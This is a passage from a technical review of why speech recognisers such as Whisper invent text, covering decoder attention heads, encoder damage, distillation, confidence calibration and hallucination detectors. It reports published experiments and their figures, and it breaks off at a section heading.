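An invented sentence can also influence the text that follows it, because OpenAI's software can give the decoder the previous window's transcript as context when it transcribes long recordings. The software also uses Whisper's timestamps to decide where the next window begins, so a wrong timestamp can put that window in the wrong place. In tests by Radford and colleagues on seven collections of long recordings, carrying text forward lowered the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, but the rate on jargon-heavy clips from a late-night television show rose from 4.6% to 6.2%. These figures cover every kind of error, so they do not show how much of the rise came from invented text.

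The decoder ends a transcript only when it gives the end marker a higher probability than any word. Zolkepli argues that stopping is what Whisper does worst. The no-speech token is meant to let the decoder stop before the first word, but Radford and colleagues found that the token's probability alone was not enough to reliably identify windows without speech.

Recognisers that don't build on their own output can write text for noise much less often. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 and a CTC recogniser on 8,732 clips of city sounds. Whisper wrote text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. This fits the feedback account, although the two models were also trained on different data. The evidence from clip length is weaker. Barański and colleagues found that the hallucination rate changes with clip length, and *Reducing Hallucinated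 Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) interprets this as a sign that token-by-token decoding plays a role. But clip length also affects what the encoder receives, so the effect could start in the encoder.

### Attention heads in the decoder

Whisper's decoder does seem to receive information that nobody is speaking. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 clips with speech and 400 without, focusing on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as words. They trained a simple classifier on the decoder's internal values at the last token, and it separated the two groups perfectly using values from any layer between 10 and 28. This result may overstate how clear the signal is while Whisper is writing, because the two groups came from different collections and the values at the last token also reflect the words already written. Still, it suggests that Whisper can write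 a sentence even when its internal values distinguish the clip from speech.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the parts of the decoder responsible. Each of large-v3's 32 decoder layers has 20 self-attention heads, which each weigh the earlier tokens differently. The researchers switched off one head number at a time, from 0 to 19, in every layer and measured how often Whisper wrote something for the city sounds. Switching off any of eight heads lowered the rate, and switching off head 1 alone cut it by more than 30%. Wang and colleagues call the other twelve robust because switching them off raised the rate. The increase means little, since Whisper had stayed silent on only about three clips to begin with.

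They then switched off combinations of heads and checked what this did to ordinary transcription, using clean and more difficult audiobook recordings:

| Heads switched off | City sounds with any output | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
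| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that three of the 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. The cause is less localised than this suggests, because three head numbers across 32 layers amount to 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads, and heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together also left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone, so the heads' effects don't simply add together.

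Switching heads off also damages transcription, so the researchers retrained the heads instead. They froze the rest of the model and trained heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through this data, Whisper wrote text for 15.51% of the city sounds, and outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. The word error rate rose only slightly, from 2.12% to 2.19% on clean recordings and from 4.07% to 4.13% on difficult ones. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data, Whisper wrote almost nothing for noise, but its word error rate on speech reached 100%.

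Retraining these heads changes the behaviour, but that does not prove that the behaviour starts there. Wang and colleagues did not retrain three other heads for comparison. Zolkepli found that retraining attention alone had little effect. Those models still wrote words on 76% to 91% of real recordings without speech, even when the training data also included spoken versions of the stock phrases. Also retraining the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention, lowered the rate in all 15 matched comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the training data did not include the spoken phrases. The two studies' results may not conflict, because they used different recordings and training data, and Wang and colleagues counted any output while Zolkepli's figures count only words. But the results make it hard to attribute the behaviour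 to a few heads. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that changing the encoder's output can also reduce hallucinations.

### Damaged encoders

In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a recogniser's output loses its connection to the sound, which they call a grounding failure. They studied two Nvidia recognisers without Whisper's kind of decoder: a transducer and the CTC model that Wang and colleagues compared with Whisper. Both learned from English collections that include audiobooks, telephone calls and parliamentary speeches.

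Their encoders process the sound through sequences of 18 and 17 blocks. The researchers bypassed one block at a time, passing its input straight on, and transcribed 200 recordings in each of seven conditions, such as echo or telephone compression. They measured the share of transcripts that diverged completely from the reference, which nearly always meant that the two had no four consecutive words in common. Bypassing any one of the middle blocks raised this share by at most 8.5 percentage points. Bypassing the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points for the CTC model and 42 to 88 points for the transducer.

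The damaged recognisers did not invent sentences, however. Sayed and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 354 outputs from their experiments, and it labelled none as fluent fabrication. Only 120 of these outputs came from bypassing the last block. The rest came from bypassing a middle block, as a control, or from disrupting the transducer's prediction network. With the last block bypassed, the CTC model mostly produced garbled text such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", while 98% of the transducer's outputs were loops or similar collapses. Finding no fabrication in the 120 last-block outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

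Sayed and colleagues conclude that lost grounding is necessary for fluent invention but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is close to true by definition, since text unrelated to the audio cannot be following it. The more informative claim is that it is not sufficient, which suggests that fluent invention also needs a decoder that can write sentences without using the audio. CTC models have no such decoder, and a transducer's prediction network is small.

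Glazer and colleagues did a similar experiment on Whisper, with different results. They passed the output of earlier encoder layers to the decoder, skipping the remaining encoder layers. The first 20 or so layers mostly gave empty text or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes began with words close to the real ones and continued with fluent text that the speaker hadn't said. For a speaker who said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe an agitating day, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, loops became common and cleared up only in the last two layers.

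They repeated this with Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM that joins Whisper's encoder to a large language model. The model wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. The sentence probably comes from a collection of acted speech used to train emotion recognition. So when the encoder's output was incomplete, this decoder also produced text from its training. No team has yet damaged Whisper and the Nvidia models in the same way on the same recordings, so the difference between them could also come from model size or training data.

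Expectation affects the encoder as well. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences containing an unexpected word that sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Because the two share an encoder, the language model or its training probably accounts for the extra errors. But the researchers recovered the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors by disrupting parts of the encoder with values from white noise. They tried many parts, so some of these recoveries may be luck. The errors are also misrecognitions rather than hallucinations, but they are evidence against the idea that the encoder handles only sound and the decoder handles expectation.

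### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Developers often use Whisper to transcribe large amounts of audio and then train a new recogniser on the transcripts. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Zolkepli lists Distil-Whisper, the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, and Granary, a corpus that Nvidia used to train newer versions of Canary and Parakeet. The developers of all three filtered out bad transcripts. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech in European Union languages, flags segments where Whisper produced nonsense so that developers can leave them out.

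Zolkepli argues that this filtering preserves the problem. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes the clip, and the new model never learns that the correct transcript was empty. It learns to match Whisper on clear speech and, Zolkepli argues, inherits Whisper's expectations on all other audio. Most speech collections also leave out stretches where nobody is talking, so the new model sees few empty transcripts.

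Zolkepli's measurements support only the last step, by showing a large gap in hallucinations between uncut audio and audio cut to speech. The main tests covered three models from OpenAI and two Malay versions of Whisper, but none of the distilled models. A new model trained without empty examples could behave unpredictably over silence, but not necessarily as Whisper does. There is also some evidence against simple inheritance. Wang and colleagues report that Distil-Whisper's developers found it hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings. Zolkepli also notes that Nvidia added non-speech audio when training Canary-1B-v2, so that model did have examples of when to write nothing.

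New models could also learn from invented text that filters miss. *MOSEL* flags loops and meaningless strings but not errors of meaning. A fluent sentence that nobody said would therefore pass this check and be treated as a correct transcript in the next model's training data.

Large-v3 was itself partly distilled from large-v2. According to Hugging Face, large-v2 wrote the transcripts for 4 million of large-v3's 5 million hours of training audio. Large-v3 still invents text, but less often than large-v2, both on Zolkepli's room-tone clips and on the difficult earnings calls in HALAS. The inventions that remain may not come from large-v2, because large-v3 could have learned the same phrases directly from the other million hours, whose transcripts were loosely checked.

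## Do confidence scores show which words were not heard?

Confidence scores reveal only some of the words that a recogniser made up. Scores tend to fall when a recording is unclear, but made-up words that read fluently can score as high as clear speech. On clips labelled by human listeners, a detector built on Whisper's own checks scored slightly lower than flagging every clip would have. Detectors that use the decoder's internal values do much better, but they still miss about a third of the clips with hallucinations.

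### From token probabilities to a score

At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the token the decoder writes is that token's confidence score. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this probability, so 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less confidence.

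OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create transcription* presents these log-probabilities as a guide to the model's confidence. In its example, somebody with a sore knee says "I want to see the doctor tomorrow ideally". The opening "Hey" has a log-probability of −1.04, or 35%. "Ideally" gets 56%, and "doctor" gets more than 99.999%. But "doctor" is also easy to guess after a complaint about a knee, and the score doesn't show how much the sound contributed to it. The page lists three models that return log-probabilities, and OpenAI's gpt-transcribe is not among them.

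### Whisper's three checks

Whisper's software computes three numbers for each segment of text and uses them to decide whether to keep the segment. OpenAI's *Transcriptions* defines the numbers and gives thresholds for the hosted version. The last column shows their values for a clear recording of "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day".

| Check | What it computes | Warning sign | Clear recording |
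|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | the mean of the tokens' log-probabilities | below −1 | −0.29 |
| Compression ratio | the length of the text divided by its length after compression | above 2.4 | 1.24 |
| No-speech probability | the probability of the no-speech token | above 0.6, if the average log-probability is also below −1 | 0.01 |

An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. The compression ratio is meant to detect loops, because repeated text compresses well.

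If the average log-probability is too low or the compression ratio too high, the software transcribes the window again at a higher temperature. The temperature divides the logits before softmax, so raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Whisper starts at 0, where it always selects the most probable tokens. It then tries 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0, choosing tokens at random according to the adjusted probabilities. The GDELT Project quotes Whisper's creators as saying that these retries reduce the chance of a loop but also the chance that the text is correct. When the GDELT Project turned the retries off for a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript. The random choices may also explain why invented text in transcripts of the AphasiaBank recordings changed between runs.

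The no-speech check works only when the text already looks doubtful. According to SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, a note on a change to Whisper's code, a window counts as silence only if it has failed the log-probability check. Suppose the no-speech probability for a silent window is 0.95, but the decoder writes "thank you for watching" and gives each token a probability of 0.90. The average log-probability is ln 0.90, or −0.11, which is well above the threshold of −1. The phrase repeats nothing, so it passes the compression check too. The software therefore keeps the text despite the high no-speech probability.

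Averaging can also hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a segment has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a log-probability of −0.05 and one has −3, which is a probability of about 5%. The average is (19 × −0.05 − 3) / 20, or −0.20, so the segment passes easily.

The no-speech threshold of 0.6 is the default in the open-source software, according to Mintlify's copy of its settings. OpenAI's documentation for the hosted version gives 1.0. No probability can exceed 1.0, so that threshold would never mark a segment as silent. The 1.0 may be a misprint.

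### Overconfidence in noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how Whisper's confidence changes as a recording gets noisier. They tested the medium-sized English version on 400 sentences, each mixed with noise at 29 levels. The noise had the average spectrum and rhythm of speech but contained no words. At the mildest level (+10 decibels) the speech had ten times the power of the noise, and at the harshest (−18 decibels) the noise had about 63 times the power of the speech.

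The researchers call a token overconfident if it is wrong but has a confidence score of at least 0.7. They also report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort tokens into ten bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, weighting each band by its number of tokens. A value of 0 means perfect calibration. The table shows both measures before and after a correction they designed.

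| Speech level relative to noise | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Overconfident tokens, before | Overconfident tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
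| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Whisper's word error rate began to rise quickly below 0 decibels, but its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, so its calibration held up until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels. In the loudest noise, confidence no longer matched accuracy, and more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence scores.

These figures don't show how often Whisper invents words with high confidence. Before measuring calibration, Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations, using the same three kinds of measure that Whisper's software checks. Any fluent inventions that remained would still count as wrong tokens, but the study doesn't separate them from misheard words.

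The correction uses two small networks. One predicts which tokens are overconfident, and the other sets a temperature above 1 for each of those tokens, which lowers its confidence. For example, if only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, and confidence in the first token falls to 0.75.

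The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 across all recordings at −5 decibels or below. It made calibration worse between −5 and +5 decibels, perhaps because the researchers trained it only on the noisier recordings. It also barely helped separate right tokens from wrong ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of correct tokens rejected equals the share of wrong tokens accepted. It fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even in the mildest noise, the uncorrected rate was about 25%, so a threshold that accepted a quarter of the wrong tokens would also reject a quarter of the correct ones.

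### Detectors tested against human labels

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such numbers reveal hallucinations. It used Whisper large-v3's transcripts in HALAS, the earnings-call dataset in which listeners marked invented text. The detectors classified each clip by whether it contained a hallucination.

They scored the detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged clips that really contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of clips with hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. These are the results on the test clips:

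| Detector | F1 with a reference transcript | F1 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three checks | not applicable | 23.6% |
| Features of the text | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Language model as judge | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Decoder's internal values | not applicable | 62.1% |
| Text features and internal values combined | 68.3% | not applicable |

The detector based on Whisper's checks was a simple classifier trained on the three numbers. Barański and colleagues' results for the same test clips imply that about 15% of them contain a hallucination. Flagging every clip would therefore give a precision of about 15%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 26%, slightly higher than the classifier's. F1 depends on the detector's threshold, so the three numbers may contain a little more information than this comparison suggests.

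The test also included few of the cases that two of the checks are meant to catch. HALAS excludes clips without speech, the target of the no-speech probability, and only 0.5% of large-v3's transcripts in the dataset contain looping, the target of the compression ratio. The result is therefore mostly evidence against the average log-probability. The other two checks may be more useful on silence and loops.

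#### Text features and language-model judges

A reference transcript makes it easier to detect hallucinations from the text. When Jasiński and colleagues used one, they could compare words, characters and meaning, and their best classifier found 74.1% of the clips with hallucinations. Otherwise they had to rely on signs such as speaking rate, how predictable the text was according to another language model, and how well a separate recogniser could align the text with the audio.

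Each feature was scored on its own by the chance that a random clip with a hallucination gets a more suspicious value than a random clip without one, so guessing would score 50%. Among features that need no reference transcript, the number of characters per second did best at 68.2%, followed by predictability at 66.0% and alignment at 60.8%. A list of phrases that Whisper often invents scored 77.6% when the detector could check that a phrase was missing from the reference transcript, but only 53.8% when it could not, because people on earnings calls also say phrases like "thank you".

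Language models did no better as judges. With a reference transcript and a general prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had an F1 of about 41%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 49.3%. Adding a list of text Whisper is known to invent to Gemini 3.0 Flash's prompt raised its score to 56.2%, and ten worked examples raised it to 58.7%. When the researchers adapted the prompt and removed the reference, leaving the model only fluent text to judge, the score fell to 32.8%.

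#### Reading the decoder's internal values

The best detector that needs no reference uses values from inside Whisper's decoder. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network to read these values at every step of a transcript. On the test clips it had a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%, for an F1 of 62.1%. They also report an F1 of 65.5% from cross-validation, in which they repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest. Barański and colleagues had used only the values at the end of the transcript and reached 53.1% with one decoder layer and 56.1% with three, so reading the whole sequence seems to help.

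In simpler probes, the decoder's information about hallucinations was clearest in the middle layers and weaker in the first six and the last five. Because the last layers lead directly to the token probabilities, some of this information may never reach the confidence score. That would help to explain why a detector that uses the same model's internal values can do better than the score.

Even this detector would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. It wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the test clips that had no hallucination. HALAS concentrates on difficult audio, and across the whole collection of calls, the rough lower limit for the share of clips with hallucinations was 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 clips would include 150 with hallucinations. The detector would find about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 840 other clips, so about one flag in nine would be right. Easier clips may cause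 fewer false alarms, but somebody should measure this before relying on the detector.

Combining the internal values with the text features gave the best F1, 68.3%. The gain came from precision, which rose to 71.0%, while recall was 65.7%. Because this detector needs a reference transcript, it can help a developer evaluate Whisper on recordings people have already transcribed, but it can't check a new consultation.

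#### The words that every detector missed

Jasiński and colleagues also compared which hallucinations the text detector, the language model and the internal detector found. All three found the same 39%, mostly inventions of several words, which were easier to detect. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" and "the". The language model found only 40% of one-word inventions, the internal detector 59% and the text detector 67%.

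The researchers say that nobody could identify these extra function words without the audio. Grammar often makes a function word highly probable, so an extra one can look natural and get a high confidence score. The internal detector had some access to the sound through the decoder, but it missed these words too. Some of these errors will be harmless, but an extra "was" can turn a present symptom into a past one.

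### Entropy and attention

Other researchers have looked for better signals in the rest of the model's output. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If four other tokens have 0.1 each, it is 1.23. The usual confidence score is 0.6 in both cases, but entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives.

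Laptev and Ginsburg tested several ways of computing confidence scores on a CTC recogniser and a transducer. They recommend one that gives more weight to unlikely tokens and scores each word by its least certain piece. For the CTC model, it raised their measure of how well the scores find wrong words from 14.6% to 30.8% on clean audiobooks and from 32.4% to 47.0% on harder ones.

The entropy score helped much less with invented words. The researchers ran the recognisers on pure noise, so every word they produced was invented, and set the threshold to reject 5% of the correct words in the harder audiobooks. For the CTC model, ordinary confidence rejected 36.8% of the invented words, the recommended entropy score rejected 37.7%, and the best version rejected 40.5%. Even with the best version, around 60% of the invented words passed the threshold.

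Attention is more direct evidence than a confidence score because it shows which parts of the input a model draws on. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied two speech LLMs, Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio, in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. When these models transcribe correctly, some attention heads move steadily forward through the audio as the text grows. During a hallucination, these heads often stop moving forward and return to the start of the recording.

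The researchers turned such patterns into four measures. The most useful one on its own was the share of attention that goes to the audio:

attention to audio / (attention to audio + attention to the text written so far)

Two others track how widely a head spreads its attention over the audio or the text. The last measures how similar a head's attention to the audio is from one step to the next, since this attention barely changes once the head has stopped moving forward. The researchers averaged these values over each transcript and trained a simple classifier on 40,000 recordings of European Parliament speeches.

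| Recordings | Model | F1, average entropy | F1, best attention detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary speeches | Voxtral-3B | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Parliamentary speeches | Qwen2-Audio | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Telephone calls | Voxtral-3B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Telephone calls | Qwen2-Audio | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Attention-based detectors did better than uncertainty on the kind of speech they had learned from, but lost this advantage on telephone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, they flagged 67% to 79% of the calls, although only about 21% counted as hallucinations. Average entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, was about three times as high on the calls as on the speeches, so it was a better warning sign there. Entropy was least helpful on clean recordings, where errors were rare and the models were usually confident.

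These scores depend on labels that the researchers assigned automatically by comparing each transcript with its reference. In a sample that people had checked, 98% of the outputs labelled as hallucinations were hallucinations, but the automatic labelling found only 44% of the hallucinations that people had marked. A detector that correctly flagged one of the missed hallucinations would be scored as wrong.

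In one example, the German reference has a speaker thanking a commissioner and introducing a minister, but Voxtral wrote a greeting to the president, the commissioner and the members of parliament. The average entropy of its output was 0.09, close to the corpus average, so the entropy detector did not flag it, but the attention detector did. A minister might well open with such a greeting, and the recording may have run on into the next speech. If so, Voxtral's transcript was right and the reference was incomplete. Checking this would require the recording.

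### Why better calibration is not enough

Even perfect calibration would not show whether a recogniser had used the sound, because a program that receives no audio could also be perfectly calibrated. Such a program could be given the correct words so far and write the most probable next word, using that word's probability given the earlier words as its confidence score. If those probabilities are accurate, 95% of the words with a score of 0.95 will be right, and so will 30% of those with a score of 0.30.

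Calibration is also an average over a collection, so it can hide a small number of invented words. Suppose a recogniser is perfectly calibrated on speech, but one in every hundred words it writes is invented during silence and given a score of 0.90. Those words are always wrong, so their scores should be 0, but they add at most 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009, to the calibration error. That is less than a quarter of the error that Huo and colleagues measured for Whisper in the mildest noise.

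Calibration is still useful when only the average matters. A newsroom that wants to send its worst transcripts to human typists needs scores that match accuracy, but it may not need to know why a transcript is poor. A doctor checking one dose does need to know whether the number was audible.

Adjusting the confidence score cannot show whether a word was heard. A formula that uses only the score gives the same result for the dose hidden by a cough and the dose spoken aloud, because both start at 0.80. A correction with more inputs could distinguish them, but only if one input reflects the sound of that particular word.

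Huo and colleagues' correction gets direct information about the sound only from a summary of the recording's first three seconds, which is the same for every token. Removing that summary reduced the correction's improvement in calibration by only about 3%, while removing the token's identity reduced it by about 12%. The correction can adjust for noisy recordings and for words that are often wrong, but finding out whether a word was heard requires comparing the word's score with and without its sound.

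## How can the contribution of the sound to a word be measured?

The most direct method is to silence the part of the recording that contains the word and measure how far the word's probability falls. When researchers did this with six recognisers in 2026, a third to a half of the correctly transcribed words kept at least half of their probability. Many of those words were probably audible but easy to guess, and the method cannot tell them apart from words that nobody could have heard. It also needs a correct transcript, so it cannot yet check a new recording.

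### Scores from the acoustic model alone

Many recognisers of the 1990s made it easy to assess the sound separately. A neural network took a few frames of audio at a time and assigned a probability to each phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound. A later stage combined these probabilities with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to find the words. The network's output therefore provided a confidence score that was mostly free of expectations about words.

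Williams and Renals compared several confidence scores for such recognisers in 1997. *Improving Posterior-Based Confidence Measures in Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition Systems* (Bernardis and Bourlard, 1998) reports that the score taken directly from the network worked best for single phonemes. For whole words, a score based on how many rival words the recogniser was still considering did better, but on broadcast news it sometimes did worst.

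Bernardis and Bourlard improved the acoustic score for words by averaging twice. For a word with J phonemes, where phoneme j lasts n_j frames, the score is:

confidence = (1/J) × Σ_j [ (1/n_j) × Σ_t log P(phoneme j | sound at frame t) ]

The inner average covers the frames of one phoneme, and the outer average covers the phonemes of the word. Suppose a word has two phonemes that last ten frames each and fit well, with a probability of 0.90 per frame, and a third that lasts two frames and fits badly, at 0.05. Averaging the logarithms over all 22 frames gives a score equivalent to a probability of 0.69. Averaging within each phoneme and then across the three phonemes gives 0.34, because the short, badly fitting phoneme counts as much as each of the others. The difference matters because a wrong word often shares most of its phonemes with the right one. On single words spoken over the telephone,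 using this score to reorder the recogniser's five best guesses cut the word error rate by 34%.

If a cough hid the dose, the score would probably be low, because a cough fits the phonemes of "seventy-five" badly however common that dose is. Expectation still has some effect on the score, because the language model helps choose which word gets scored and the network has learned that some phonemes are more common than others. Bernardis and Bourlard tried to remove this second effect by dividing by each phoneme's overall frequency, but the results were never satisfactory.

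### Recognisers with and without context

A low acoustic score shows that a word was unclear, but not whether context changed the result. To find that out, researchers compared a recogniser that used context with one that did not.

Ketabdar and Hermansky (2006), in *Identifying unexpected words using in-context and out-of-context phoneme posteriors*, computed two sets of phoneme probabilities for every frame. One came from the sound alone. The other also took account of the vocabulary, the grammar and the rest of the utterance. They measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

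D = Σ S log₂(S / C)

S is a phoneme's probability from the sound alone, C is its probability with context, and the sum covers all phonemes. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is 0. Suppose the sound alone gives "th" a probability of 0.80 and "f" 0.20, but context changes these to 0.01 and 0.99. D is then 4.6 bits, a strong sign that context outweighed the sound.

In one test, a speaker said "five three zero" to a recogniser whose vocabulary lacked "three". The divergence rose sharply at the missing word, where the recogniser had to fit another digit to the sound. The researchers removed each word from the vocabulary in turn and tested the method on 2,169 recordings of spoken digits. The method detected the missing words with fewer false alarms than the twice-averaged acoustic score did.

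Later work applied the idea to ordinary conversation. *Out-of-vocabulary word detection and beyond* (Kombrink, Hannemann and Burget, 2010) gives the example of a speaker who said "sort of a blueish medium". The word "blueish" was not in the recogniser's vocabulary, and it wrote "sort of evolution you", so the unknown word also caused errors in the words around it. A recogniser that could also write fragments of words could at best have written "sort of a", then the sounds of "blueish", then "medium". *Combination of strongly and weakly constrained recognizers for reliable detection of OOVS* (2008) found that the comparison is also suitable for detecting recognition errors in general.

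A word can be right even when the sound and the context disagree. Ketabdar and Hermansky point out that context may be right where the reading of the sound is wrong, as when a listener correctly works out a mumbled word. A cough would also cause a large divergence, because the probabilities estimated from sound alone would be spread over many phonemes, while those estimated from context would be concentrated on a few. The comparison therefore finds words that the recogniser chose because of context, whether or not they are correct.

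### Removing the encoder's output

End-to-end recognisers have no separate acoustic model whose output can be read, so researchers instead removed the sound and measured what the network still predicted.

Variani, Rybach and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)*, built this into a modified transducer at Google. The encoder produces a vector f for the sound, and the prediction network produces a vector g for the text so far. The joint network J turns their sum into logits J(f + g), one for each possible token. Leaving out f gives J(g), and applying softmax to J(g) gives an estimate of the prior.

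The estimate is justified when J(f + g) is close to J(f) + J(g), so that sound and text contribute separately to each logit. If J is strongly nonlinear, the effect of the text depends on the accompanying sound, and J(g) alone cannot describe it. Variani and colleagues found that f + g in their own network mostly stayed in the range where J is nearly linear.

Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, extended the method to ordinary transducers and encoder-decoder models, with no retraining. Their purpose was to move a recogniser to a new kind of speech for which they had plenty of text but no transcribed recordings. They scored each candidate transcript W for a recording A as follows:

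score(W) = log P(W | A) + λ_T log P_T(W) − λ_I log P_I(W)

P(W | A) is the recogniser's usual probability. P_T is a language model trained on text from the new domain, and P_I is the estimated internal language model. The weights λ_T and λ_I control how much of P_T to add and how much of P_I to subtract.

The researchers tested a transducer on audiobooks after it had been trained on 30,000 hours of searches, dictation and conversations from Microsoft services. Its word error rate on the clean recordings was 8.97%. Adding a language model trained on books reduced the rate to 7.53%, and subtracting the transducer's internal language model as well reduced it to 6.36%. Subtraction even helped on dictation similar to the training data, where the rate fell from 15.77% to 14.70%.

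The formula can also measure how much one word depends on the sound. With λ_T at 0 and λ_I at 1, the score becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's confidence to its prior, which contrastive decoding uses to choose words. But the score's accuracy depends on the estimate of the prior, and setting the encoder's output to zero may give a poor estimate.

#### Why zero may be the wrong input

Researchers judge language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Meng and colleagues trained an ordinary language model on their recogniser's transcripts and got a perplexity of 30.1. The internal language model's perplexity was 99.4 in the transducer and 796.7 in the encoder-decoder model. Pure guessing would give about 4,000.

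Meng and colleagues suggest that the encoder-decoder model's decoder needs the encoder's help to model language at all, so the result may not mean that the model had weak expectations. During training, the decoder always received information about a recording, so its behaviour when given zeros instead may reveal little about what it expects when a word is unclear.

Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) tested more realistic replacements in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*. They argued that any bias the encoder always adds is part of the prior, so they tried the average of the vectors that attention normally passes to the decoder, and also trained a small network to supply suitable vectors from the text alone. The table gives perplexities for telephone calls and for difficult audiobooks, and the word error rate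 on a separate set of difficult audiobooks after subtracting each estimate.

| Replacement for the sound | Perplexity, telephone calls | Perplexity, audiobooks | Word error rate, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 114.2 | 741 | 6.96% |
| Average vector | 39.1 | 662 | 6.74% |
| Small trained network | 25.6 | 311 | 6.53% |

The error rate was 7.59% with an external language model and no subtraction. The results suggest that using zeros reveals only part of what the decoder expects. The trained network's perplexity overstates the case for it a little, because the researchers trained the network to lower perplexity and it may have learned some language of its own. They kept it very small to limit this.

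Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, consider zeros a reasonable substitute for the encoder's output when a normalisation layer keeps that output close to zero on average and the speech resembles the training data. They warn that the estimate can become unpredictable on other speech, which is where it would be most useful to know how much the recogniser guessed.

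A better replacement would still miss any expectations inside the encoder. The errors that Glazer and colleagues provoked with phrases such as "white lice" suggested that Whisper's encoder contains some. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, found stronger evidence in a CTC recogniser, which has no separate decoder. They trained it on audiobooks, tested it on TED talks with an external language model, and subtracted various estimates of the recogniser's own prior. The word error rate was 15.9% without subtraction, 14.9% with an estimate based only on how common each token was, and 13.8% with the best estimate that also used the preceding tokens.

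The more detailed prior helped, which it should not have done if the recogniser had learned nothing about word order. This result qualifies the textbook view that CTC does not implicitly learn a language model. Removing an encoder's output can therefore remove part of the prior along with the sound, which makes the sound's contribution look too large.

### Silencing one word

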